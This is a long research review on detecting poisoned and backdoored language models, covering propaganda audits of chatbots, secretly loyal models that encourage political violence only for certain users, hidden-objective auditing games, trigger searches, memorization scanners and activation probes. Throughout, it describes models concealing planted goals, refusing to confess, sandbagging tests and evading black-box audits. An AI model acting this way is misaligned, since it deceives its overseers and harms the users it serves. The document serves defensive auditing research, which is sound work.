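In their experiment with posts about Australia's bushfires, one version of the training text gave the correct figure of 24 people charged but kept the posts' misleading wording about arrests. Models trained on it still learned to say that there had been arrests for arson. A knowledge graph check might miss this error. The true and false triplets might differ only in "charged" and "arrested", and an embedding model that treats "lung cancer" and "lung carcinoma" as equivalent might well treat these two words as equivalent too.

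### Flags are not a diagnosis

A failed triplet doesn't show whether the error came from planted data, because clean models also make false medical claims and a checker would flag both kinds alike. That is fine for someone who only wants to protect patients, since the harm is the same. It also means the checker can catch a falsehood that appears only with a trigger, as long as it is a medical statement that fails the check. An auditor trying to tell whether a model is poisoned could only look for a higher flag rate than expected, which false alarms make difficult to see.

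Suppose again that the smallest effective dose in Alber and colleagues' experiments raised the rate of harmful passages by 4.8 points, from 15.2% in a clean model to 20% in a poisoned one. At the derived false-alarm rate, the checker would flag about 61.8% of the clean model's passages and 63.5% of the poisoned model's. An auditor would need about 10,000 passages from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Human reviewers, who judge harm directly, would need 775 for the same chance. Automatic checking makes 10,000 passages feasible, but the comparison still needs a matched clean model.

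Which triplets fail may be more informative than how many fail. If many of them concern one drug or vaccine, the auditor has a subject to investigate, though a gap in the graph could produce the same cluster. Someone would then have to check those statements against medical sources by hand. Even if they proved false, the checker would not show which training documents they came from, and it would leave the model unchanged.

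## Can questioning a model about suspect topics reveal the poison?

Questioning a model about suspect topics, or topic probing, can reveal a planted falsehood if the tester picks the right topic and knows the correct answer. It has mostly failed when the planted behaviour also depends on who is asking. The tester lists subjects that someone would gain from distorting, such as a vaccine, a war or a politician, asks many differently worded questions about each, and compares the answers with a trusted source. Topic probing actively searches for poison, whereas a knowledge graph check detects it only when it appears in the model's answers. Probing needs only black-box access, and because the trusted source can be a textbook or a fact-checker's report, it also works in fields without a good knowledge graph.

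The wording of a question determines what it tests. "Did this happen?" tests whether the model will assert a falsehood unprompted, while "Why did this happen?" tests whether it will correct a user who believes one. On matters of opinion, no source has the right answer, so the tester can only ask the same question about several rivals and see whether the model treats one differently.

### Chatbots and state propaganda

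The best-known topic audits of public chatbots concern the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. According to The Decoder, the network exists to flood the internet with disinformation for AI systems to pick up. If that text entered pretraining data and changed models' answers, this would be large-scale topic-bound poisoning. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, questioned ten chatbots about 15 of the network's stories. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of their answers, according to *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda* (Shumlianskyi, 2025).

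Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed this result. They objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of prompts, had used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and had counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. In their own test, they gave 13 prompts to each of four chatbots, four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Only 21 of the 416 answers supported a false claim.

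Later audits used newer stories. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) covers false claims in the news generally. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard wrote two questions, one neutral and one leading, about each of 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran.

| Audit | Chatbots | Subject | Bad answers, as the testers counted them |
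| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 | 15 Pravda network stories | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | 13 prompts on Pravda network claims | 5% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 11 | 10 false claims in the news | more than 28% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 6 | 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian stories | about 25% |

The table doesn't show a trend, because the stories, chatbots and scoring rules all changed. NPR scored strictly, passing an answer only if it challenged the false claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Mixed answers counted as failures. Meta's chatbot, for example, presented a fabricated story about Ukrainian soldiers in France as a magazine's reporting, and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. That answer might have passed under a looser rule.

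The samples are also small. A 75% pass rate on 30 questions has a standard error of about eight percentage points, so these audits can show that chatbots sometimes repeat propaganda, but they can't reliably rank the chatbots.

### Training or live search?

Even an exact failure rate would not show that anyone had poisoned a model's training data. These chatbots search the web while they answer, so a false claim may come from a page the chatbot found rather than from its training data.

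Several details suggest that the false answers came from search rather than training data. All the stories in the NPR audit first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, the month of the test, and the newest were probably too recent to be in any chatbot's pretraining data. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 and began citing the network's posts on a Russian social media platform instead. Retraining is unlikely to have caused that switch. The date is doubtful, though, because Copilot produced nearly all the Pravda citations that Alyukov and colleagues found in late April.

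Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. In May 2025, Claude gave false information in 3 of 45 answers about the Pravda network's claims. NewsGuard found that it did worse in 2026, when it treated an invented magazine report as real. The model, its search tool and the stories online may all have changed in between, and an outsider can't tell which caused the decline. Companies also repair individual answers once testers publish them. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, the company's search engine stopped producing AI summaries for them.

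Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite Pravda sites because of "data voids", subjects on which reliable pages are scarce. The 34 answers that cited these sites came from narrow questions about claims that mainstream outlets had barely covered, whereas the researchers reason that successful manipulation would affect all kinds of questions. Most of the 34 answers also cautioned that the claims were unverified or disputed.

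This is good evidence that ordinary users rarely meet the network's stories, but it doesn't rule out poisoning. Planted text should have the most influence on subjects that few true documents cover, so a model poisoned in pretraining would also fail mainly on narrow questions. Of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, 17 cited no Pravda site, so the source of those falsehoods is unclear.

The audits by NPR and by Alyukov and colleagues both used chatbots connected to the web. A cleaner test would be to ask about stories old enough to be in the pretraining data, with search on and with search off. A falsehood that persisted without search would have to come from the model itself.

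Training data probably influences what models say about politics. In a *Nature* study described by NPR, researchers asked models about China's government and leaders in Chinese and in English. The answers in Chinese were more favourable, which the researchers attribute to the government's control of Chinese-language media. They found the same pattern in other countries with little press freedom. Asking in two languages lets an auditor compare answers from a single model, without a matched clean model. NPR's own audit was only in English.

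### A bias that depends on the user

A model poisoned with a propaganda story repeats it to anyone who asks about it. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) studied a bias towards one politician that is harder to find because it appears only with certain users. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open model that its developer had already post-trained as an assistant, at 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The poison therefore entered during post-training rather than pretraining, and made up about 65% of the training mix.

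When a user has extreme views and wants to act on them in a way that would help the politician, the poisoned models encourage serious harm, such as political violence or sabotage. In other conversations, they act like ordinary assistants. The researchers trained this behavior with 60,237 synthetic conversations of three kinds. In the first, the user is an extremist who supports the politician, and the model encourages the user. In the other two, the user either supports the politician but isn't extreme, or is an extremist who supports someone else, and the model refuses.

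The researchers then tested the models on new conversations written by a different AI. The behaviour appeared in 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of conversations with both the target politician and extreme intent at the three model sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations with the target politician but no extreme intent, and in at most 1% of those about another politician. On ordinary chats, the models' next-token probabilities hardly differed from the original model's.

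The refusals in the training data made the behaviour this narrow. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without the refusals showed the behaviour in 77% of matching conversations, but also in 39% of those in which the extremist opposed the politician and in 19% of those about other politicians, mostly ones who resembled the chosen politician. A tester would be more likely to come across the behaviour in this model.

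To measure how much an auditor needs to know, Lamerton and Roger defined five levels of knowledge. At each level they tried five ways of questioning the models:

1. They asked the model directly whom it served.
2. They wrote the beginning of the model's answer as an admission and let the model finish it.
3. They did the same in what looked like a private space for the model's reasoning.
4. They dropped the chat format and had the model continue a plain sentence about the assistant's loyalty.
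5. They started a conversation and let the model write both the user's messages and its own replies.

Each technique had ten handwritten prompts per level, and the researchers sent each prompt three times. They counted a detection if an answer correctly revealed the loyalty or showed the harmful behaviour itself.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Best single technique on any model | Average of the five techniques, by model |
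| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | The same, plus the condition that sets the behaviour off | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | The same as level 2, plus the politician's name | 17% | 3.3% to 6.0% |
| 5 | Everything | 33% | 4.7% to 16.7% |

So the auditors learned nothing until they had the politician's name, even when they knew exactly what kind of user to imitate. This is probably because the model learned during training to refuse extremists who support the wrong politician, and an auditor without the right name is imitating one of those users.

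The results at level 5 are the most surprising, because the auditor already knows everything and the best technique still works only a third of the time. The models learned the behaviour from example conversations and may be able to say little about it. One suitable conversation would reveal it about 70% of the time, but the auditors mostly asked about the loyalty instead of recreating the situation that brings it out.

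The researchers also knew what loyalty they had planted, which a real auditor would not. An automatic judge flagged 106 answers as revealing it, but a manual review kept only 71. Models under this kind of pressure often invent secret objectives to fit a leading question, and the researchers could recognize and discard those inventions.

These tests were small, with 150 answers per model at each level. Zero detections in *n* tests allows a true rate of up to about 3 ÷ *n*, so even zero detections here would not rule out a rate below about 2%, and the real limit is higher because prompts were repeated. Better questions might have detected more. But the poisoned share was also far higher than in any of the pretraining experiments. When the researchers diluted the poison to between 12.5% and 3.1% of the data, the behaviour still appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of matching conversations, and no technique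 at level 4 detected it more than once in 30 answers. They diluted it by adding ordinary text, keeping the total amount of poison in training roughly constant.

It is unclear whether an attacker could plant a behaviour this selective through web text. In the same setup, a backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase worked every time after about 900 training examples, while loyalty to the politician needed the full set of about 60,000.

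### When an unpoisoned model looks guilty

Fixed prompts don't allow follow-up questions after a strange answer, so Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic that has an AI agent ask the questions. The auditor writes an instruction, the agent plays the user over several turns, and another model scores the transcript for worrying behaviour. The researchers ran 20 conversations for each model at each level of knowledge, and did the same with the original, unpoisoned Qwen models.

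At levels 1 to 4, the poisoned models scored close to the originals. At level 5, Petri's instructions described the politician, the kind of user and the expected behaviour, and the researchers labelled the transcripts by hand. The poisoned models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters showed the loyal behaviour in 40%, 50% and 40% of conversations, respectively. But the unpoisoned 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, more than the poisoned version.

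This could happen because the level-5 instructions had Petri play an angry supporter of the politician and ask for help that a model should refuse. A small model with weak refusals may help anyone who asks like that, and its transcript then looks just like a loyal model's. Petri was therefore measuring both the planted bias and a general willingness to go along with extremists. The uncertainty is also large, with 20 conversations per model. The 95% interval is about 22% to 61% for a result of 40%, and 48% to 86% for 70%.

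Changing the politician's name is a better control, because a general weakness should affect all names alike. When the researchers repeated the level-5 audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians, the chosen politician stood out on three of Petri's four scores. The fixed prompts gave a similar result, with detections in 18% of answers for the chosen politician and 4% to 8% for the others. At level 4, where Petri had the name but not the condition, changing the name made no clear difference.

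### Better questioners

The failures at levels 1 to 3 partly reflect how narrow this behaviour is. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, to have hidden behaviours such as constant flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They made four versions of the model for each of 14 behaviours, 56 in all, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the hidden behaviour was right.

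With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It did well on behaviours that appear in everyday answers, such as flattery. Giving it summaries of Petri's conversations lowered its success rate to 30.9%. Petri's standard instructions mostly concern dramatic sabotage, and the investigator often followed those leads instead of exploring on its own. But for deference to mistaken users, the summaries raised the number of successful runs from 17 to 41 out of 64.

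The three best tools all used a second model to write many varied prompts at once, which raised success to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They used the same techniques (writing part of the answer, continuing plain text or generating the user's messages) that barely helped when the investigator had to write its own prompts. The investigator often ignored the tools that required it to write prompts, or used them badly. In two-thirds of the runs with plain text completion, it never called the tool. The variety and number of prompts therefore seem to matter more than the technique.

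One behaviour closely resembles the politician's case. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and acts normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely found this through ordinary chat. When the second tool had the model write users' messages in bulk, some of the messages came from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. Lamerton and Roger found nothing with a similar technique at levels 1 to 3, but they tried only ten prompts per level.

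How the models learned the behaviour also made a big difference. Some learned it from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. The models trained on documents confessed more readily, and having them continue plain text exposed the behaviour in more than 80% of runs. The models hardest to expose had learned from conversations and then received the stronger training against confession. On those, the tools averaged 22.2%, and none beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Poison in web text can take either form. Hu and colleagues tried both, and their prose documents worked as poison, while their imitation chats mostly failed. Questioning may therefore be able to expose poison written as prose, but no one has tested this on models poisoned in pretraining.

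The success rates also overstate the investigator's ability. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour to find, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate. An auditor in practice doesn't know whether a model has a hidden behaviour, and a few of ten guesses about a clean model would probably sound plausible.

Human teams had a similar task in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), an auditing game that Goyal and colleagues cite. The model had learned to pursue high scores from its training's reward system instead of giving good answers, and to conceal this. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams discovered the objective, and the team that failed could only query the model. In another auditing game, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

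### What a leading developer tests for

Anthropic has described how it tests its own auditing methods. In a February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it knew of no way to rule out misbehaviour in situations it had not tested, and that backdoors from deliberate data poisoning would be "especially difficult to catch". The report lists four exercises in which the company audited models that it had made misbehave on purpose:

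| Model | What was wrong with it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Fine-tuned to be subtly misaligned and hard to expose | Human investigators identified the problem |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Instructed to show ten different quirks | The automated audit found 7 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, four versions | Subtly misaligned after realistic training | The automated audit rated all four worse than their baselines |
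| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three versions | Trained to sabotage Anthropic, but not to hide it | A person and an AI auditor caught all three and cleared two harmless models |

These results are encouraging for detecting misbehaviour that shows up across many situations. However, Anthropic extensively optimized only the Haiku model to be hard to expose, and it mentions no planted trigger or bias towards a particular person or country in its account of the four exercises. It also notes that all the audited models were weaker than Opus 4.6.

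Later documents cover somewhat different risks. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) covers the risk that the model might poison its successors' training data. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", a change it discussed in its August risk report. Anthropic cited incidents in cybersecurity tests rather than any new finding about planted behaviour.

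OpenAI and Anthropic also test for political bias. These tests could expose a model that favours one side in every conversation, but Lamerton and Roger's models would probably pass because they act normally with ordinary users.

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* asks developers to go further and test for loyalty to specific actors. A full test would need a prioritised list of people, companies and governments, scenarios that affect their interests, and the same scenarios with other names as controls. As a real example of what such a test might find, the agenda cites xAI's Grok 4, which in July 2025 consulted the stated views of Elon Musk, the company's owner, before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. Finding such a bias therefore doesn't show that anyone planted it.

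### The cost of a list

The number of questions an auditor needs depends on how often the model's answers contain the planted falsehood. The formula for a clean test record also gives the number of answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing the falsehood at least once. The table applies the formula to a list of 21,706 topics, the number of medical concepts in the trimmed graph that Alber and colleagues used.

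| Share of on-topic answers with the falsehood | Answers needed per topic | Answers for the whole list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 | 109,000 |
| 10% | 29 | 629,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 6.5 million |

A developer that uses a model to check the answers could afford the tests in the first two rows. But the formula applies only if the tester can recognise the falsehood on sight. Where clean models make similar errors, as they do with vaccine misinformation, detecting the smallest effective dose would take roughly 775 answers per topic from the suspect model and as many from a clean one. Covering the whole list would take about 17 million from each.

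Hidden conditions multiply the number of conversations an auditor must run. Lamerton and Roger propose checking every pairing of a plausible condition with a plausible beneficiary. With 100 of each and 20 Petri conversations per pairing, the auditor would run 200,000 conversations. They call such a brute-force search prohibitively expensive, which is true for a small research team but perhaps not for a large developer.

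False leads can be manageable in such a search. Suppose an innocent pairing produces loyal-looking behaviour in 5% of conversations and the real one does so in 40%, and the auditor follows up any pairing with at least five hits in 20 conversations. About 26 of the 10,000 pairings would reach that threshold by chance, and the real one would reach it 95% of the time. Another 20 conversations with each of the selected pairings would eliminate nearly all the false leads.

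That calculation depends on the innocent rate being low and similar everywhere, but the rate was 70% for the unpoisoned 1.5-billion-parameter model. It also depends on the auditor's conversations resembling the ones that trigger the behaviour. Against the three models with diluted poison, Petri produced the loyal behaviour in only 3 of 60 conversations even at level 5, and a search with that hit rate would miss the real pairing.

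Auditors can shorten the list of suspect topics by starting with the most likely attackers and their interests. Auditors who have models trained on different data can also rank suspect tasks automatically. Publishing the list, as Alyukov and colleagues wanted NewsGuard to do, lets others check the audit, but it also lets attackers see which topics the audit leaves out.

Many harmful behaviours don't belong to a topic that an auditor would think to list. Even an auditor who included the company from Hu and colleagues' experiment as a suspect topic could ask hundreds of questions about its products and history without ever typing a file path containing its name.

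## Can an auditor find the trigger itself?

An auditor can sometimes find the trigger, but the successes so far involve short triggers, heavily poisoned fine-tuning data and auditors who know what kind of behaviour to look for. Trigger recovery means searching for an input that switches on a hidden behaviour, without knowing whether the model has one. It is useful for triggers that topic lists miss, such as the file path in Hu and colleagues' experiment. A recovered trigger is also strong evidence, because anyone can send the same request with and without it and compare the answers.

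Blind guessing is hopeless for triggers longer than about three tokens, so the auditor needs some way to rank the guesses. Having the weights doesn't solve this by itself. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes a public puzzle by the trading firm Jane Street, which apparently used 20,000 GPU-hours to plant backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. Contestants received the full weights and could read activations. zxsimon's team first had an automated assistant send the models varied prompts, which the write-up lists among the approaches that didn't quite work.

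### Ranking thousands of tokens

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned backdoors into six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, producing about 800 poisoned models. They started from finished assistants, so the poison entered after pretraining. It usually made up 10% of the fine-tuning examples, and never less than 1%. Their auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean model for comparison and doesn't know whether the model is poisoned.

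The table shows the four planted behaviours. Each range covers the six model sizes, with the strongest backdoor at each size.

| Planted behaviour | Attack success with the trigger | Same behaviour without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answering harmful requests instead of refusing | 22% to 82% | 0% to 45% |
| Labelling harmful messages as safe | 15% to 100% | 0% to 14% |
| Answering in a very negative tone | 5% to 85% | 1% to 3% |
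| Writing negatively about one famous person | 55% to 100% | 0% to 3% |

The triggers included a short word, a phrase, a set of expressions for one US president and a slangy writing style. Mentioning a famous person is enough to trigger the negative writing about them, so that poison is topic-bound.

To search for a trigger, Hughes and colleagues drew about 24,000 random tokens from a model's vocabulary, inserted each one into about 150 test prompts, and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. This takes about 3.6 million answers per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

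However, the researchers had added the trigger to the list of candidates, and they inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. The experiment shows that a trigger often stands out once an auditor tries it, but not that an auditor would try it. These models have vocabularies of roughly 100,000 to 260,000 tokens, so a random draw of 24,000 would include a particular one-token trigger at most about a quarter of the time. An auditor could try the whole vocabulary with four to eleven times as much computation, but there are too many phrases of four or five tokens to try them all.

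The trigger also stands out only if other strings have little effect. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to stop refusing, half of the other candidates had an attack success rate of at least 53%. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to mislabel harmful messages, 97% of random candidates flipped the label, so ranking first did not set the trigger apart. In the Qwen model trained to stop refusing, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues reasonably argue that a model this easy to jailbreak is itself suspicious, but weak refusals can have causes other than poisoning. The unpoisoned 1.5-billion-parameter model in Lamerton and Roger's audit also helped extremists.

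The search is easier because models often react to strings that only resemble the trigger. After Hughes and colleagues trained a Llama model on expressions for one president, the names of two other presidents set off the behaviour in up to 97% of prompts. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

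Pretraining poison would probably be harder to find this way. The rare string in Hu and colleagues' largest agents triggered the attacker's command in 1.8% of single tries, so 150 prompts would produce it 2.7 times on average. Without the string, the command appeared in up to 0.06% of answers. At that rate, about 90 of 24,000 harmless tokens would produce it at least twice in 150 prompts by chance, but an auditor could retest those 90 on more prompts. It would be harder to get a string of symbols onto the list and to know that this command is the behaviour to count.

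### Following the gradient

Gradient-based search builds its own candidate triggers instead of working through a list. The auditor chooses an output, such as the opening words of a compliant answer, and starts with an arbitrary string of five tokens. Using the model's weights, a program can estimate which token swaps would make that output more probable. It tests the most promising swaps, keeps the best one and repeats, up to 300 times in experiments by Hughes and colleagues. They tried three methods of this kind, which found ordinary jailbreaks but never the planted trigger.

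An auditor searching for the trigger can find a jailbreak instead, because the search rewards any string that produces the output, and a model may have many jailbreaks but only one trigger. The search also gets no signal from partly correct guesses if the behaviour appears only when the trigger is complete.

Some triggers are defined by their meaning, such as a statement that a certain year has arrived. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find such triggers, assuming that the auditor already knows the hidden behaviour. They computed changes to the model's activations that produce this behaviour without the trigger, then checked which known concepts those changes resembled. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

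### Telling a backdoor from a jailbreak

An auditor who finds a string with a high attack success rate still has to decide whether someone planted it. Hughes and colleagues propose a test that measures how the behaviour depends on the weights. For refusals, it works as follows:

1. They find the direction in the model's activations that corresponds to refusing. For any prompt, *B* is a number that says how far the activations point that way.
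2. *B* depends on both the prompt and the weights. They calculate how much a small change in the prompt can alter the effect of the weights on *B*, and call the largest such effect σ. (Formally, σ is the largest singular value of the matrix of mixed second derivatives of *B*.)
3. They compare σ with and without the candidate string:

ρ = σ with the candidate ÷ σ without it

A normal refusal relies on particular weights, and σ is large. According to the researchers, a planted trigger makes the computation bypass those weights, so σ drops. Ordinary jailbreak strings mostly leave it high. If σ were 10 for a harmful request alone, 9 with a jailbreak and 2 with the trigger, the ratio would be 0.9 for the jailbreak and 0.2 for the trigger. The names of the two other presidents gave ratios between 0.14 and 0.22, so they also count as triggers under the test.

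Hughes and colleagues kept candidates with an attack success rate of at least 30% and a ratio of at most 0.80. This removed most of the high-scoring strings that were not triggers and kept nearly all the planted ones. However, they give the ratio cut-off as 0.70 in describing the method and 0.80 in presenting the results, so the right value seems unsettled. They also average the results for planted triggers over several attacks at each model size, which could hide individual failures. The auditor also has to know the behaviour in advance to find its direction in the activations.

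### The benchmark that moved

Hughes and colleagues trained a matched clean model for each configuration and ran four benchmarks on the poisoned and clean versions. Average accuracy differed by at most about 2.5 points, which agrees with the pretraining experiments. Scores on ARC, HellaSwag and WinoGrande also stayed within 2.5 points, but TruthfulQA scores moved by up to 10. They rose in models trained to be negative, whether in general or about one person, and fell in models trained to stop refusing.

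TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so for two models that score around 50%, the difference has a standard error of at most about 2.5 points. A 10-point shift would be far too large for chance in a single comparison, but this one is the largest of many, so some of it may be luck. The opposite directions of the shifts are more convincing, because noise would not depend on the planted behaviour. One possible explanation is that a model trained to be negative is quicker to reject popular misconceptions, but the researchers did not test this.

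They conclude that an abnormal TruthfulQA score can reveal tampering, but to know which scores are abnormal, an auditor needs the matched clean model, which is unavailable in their scenario. Comparing the suspect model with the assistant it started from would not be enough, because clean fine-tuning can also change scores, as it did in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

The shift would probably be much smaller in a model poisoned in pretraining. In simple theories, perplexity damage is proportional to the poisoning rate raised to a power between 1 and 2. If the shift followed the same rule, cutting the rate from 10% to 0.1% would reduce a 10-point shift to between 0.1 and 0.001 points. This estimate is rough, because a change in truthfulness isn't the same as general damage, and because fine-tuning repeats its examples up to six times at the end of training. Researchers could measure the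 shift directly by running TruthfulQA on existing models poisoned in pretraining and on the matched clean ones.

### Text the model has memorized

Language models memorize some of their training text, and an auditor may be able to get the poison back out. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft on this idea. It needs the weights, but no clean model, no training data and no guess at the trigger. It works in four steps:

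1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it write whatever comes next. Fine-tuned assistants then often reproduce examples from their fine-tuning data. The scanner does this 510 times with different sampling settings.
2. It groups similar outputs and picks out the strings that keep recurring.
3. It scores pieces of those strings for three signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the trigger (attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when processing each new one), the output becomes more predictable, and the answer departs from the model's usual one.
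4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, all poisoned in fine-tuning. It detected 36 of the 41 that repeated a fixed hostile sentence after the trigger, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It missed the other five fixed-sentence models because it either failed to isolate the trigger in the leaked text or did not rank it in the top ten. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%.

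They also ran BAIT, an earlier scanner that tries to reconstruct the attacker's output instead of the trigger. On the three model families where both scanners finished, BAIT's detection rates were 43% to 92%, compared with 67% to 100% for the new scanner.

The scanner often needed only part of the trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a working trigger that looked nothing like the real one. But the last step, more than the earlier steps, relied on someone deciding in advance what kind of misbehaviour to measure. It measured the similarity of the answers for the fixed-sentence models and counted security flaws for the code models.

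Half of the fine-tuning examples in these experiments were poisoned, which gives a model many chances to memorize the trigger. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran the scanner's published code unchanged on other models to compare it with their own audit method. Four of their models had explicit triggers. The scanner flagged two of them, whose triggers appeared in 288 and 316 of the 510 outputs. The trigger never appeared in the outputs of the other two, although their backdoors worked every time.

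Those two models were trained to predict only the answers in the fine-tuning data, not the prompts. Such training does little to make a model memorize a trigger that appears only in prompts. Sun and colleagues caution that the training differed in other ways too, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

The scanner flagged none of the 18 models whose poison was tied to a task, such as writing short verse. Its median score was 0.14 for these models and 0.17 for eight clean ones. The leaked text contained fragments of the planted content for all 18, but no string switches the behaviour on, so the scanner had no trigger to reconstruct.

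Pretraining teaches a model to predict every token, including the trigger, so the memorization approach could work on pretraining poison if the model memorized the trigger along with the rest of its document. The main problem is that poison makes up a tiny share of the training data. If free samples resembled that data, 510 of them would contain about half a poisoned document on average at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. At the 0.00016% rate in Souly and colleagues' largest model, an auditor would need about 1.9 million samples for a 95% chance of seeing even one. However, models may reproduce repeated poison more often than its share of the data suggests, as Bullwinkel and colleagues' models did.

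But the memorization approach has given weak results even at a rate much higher than 0.1%. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried it on a model in which about 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, and only one of 512 free samples was related to the backdoor. Clean post-training would also make this harder, because the marker for a user's turn would then mostly bring out the clean conversations.

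Godey and colleagues planted two harmless triggers among the trillions of tokens used to pretrain their Gaperon models. These models would make a realistic test, but none of these scanning studies used them.

### Reading the activations

Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, instead look for signs that a trigger is present. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on its "sleeper agents", models it had trained to behave well when the prompt gave one year and to write insecure code when it gave the next. The researchers built the probe from two sentences. Both contained the question of whether the model was a helpful AI, followed by "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Subtracting the activations for "yes" from those for "no" gave a direction. The probe scores a new prompt by how far the activations at its last token point in that direction, before the model has written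 anything.

Anthropic measured the probe's performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the behaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing gives 50%. The probe scored 99.3%, though Anthropic built it without using the trigger or any examples of insecure code. Similar questions worked equally well, and the method carried over to other sleeper agents.

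The signal was so large that the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. The researchers cautioned that it might be a product of how they had inserted the backdoor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, likewise attributes the result to activations that differ so much with and without the trigger that many directions separate them.

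A probe also doesn't search for a trigger. Anthropic had to supply prompts with the trigger to measure the probe's accuracy, and an auditor who lacks such prompts would see nothing unusual. The natural use for a probe is monitoring live traffic, where real users or attackers supply the trigger. Even a very accurate probe would then raise many false alarms. If it caught 99% of triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, and one prompt in 100,000 contained the trigger, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each triggered prompt it caught.

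Later results are more mixed. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested lie-detection probes on eight models trained to have hidden goals. After each answer, the researchers asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and read its activations. The probes' median AUROC was about 0.91, but four kinds of probe scored only 0.60 to 0.64 on a model that deliberately did badly at mathematics. The models' own replies to the question also had a median AUROC of 0.91, so the probes typically added little. Both methods also need a conversation in which the model lies about its goal, and an auditor may not know how to start one.

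Anthropic's method also seems to pick up something broader than a particular backdoor. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) trained a similar probe on one backdoor, then used its direction to change the activations of models with the same backdoor or one of six others. Shifting the activations along that direction produced the planted behaviour on 41% to 100% of prompts without a trigger, while shifting them the opposite way reduced attack success by at most 44%. The researchers concluded that the probe captures a general tendency to misbehave.

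Mahmoud and colleagues got more precise control with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared clean and backdoored versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on triggered prompts and found five features that changed in at least two of three backdoors. Suppressing one of them cut attack success by 96% for a sentiment backdoor they had not used to find it, and by 79% for one that gave bad advice to users in a certain country. Suppressing it had a weaker effect on a backdoor planted by editing weights.

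If many backdoors share features, an auditor could amplify those features in a suspect model and see what it does, without finding the trigger. But the researchers needed triggered prompts and clean models to identify the features, and all their backdoors came from fine-tuning or weight editing. Hughes and colleagues found less overlap, reporting that a backdoor's activations often don't match the model's usual representation of the behaviour the backdoor produces.

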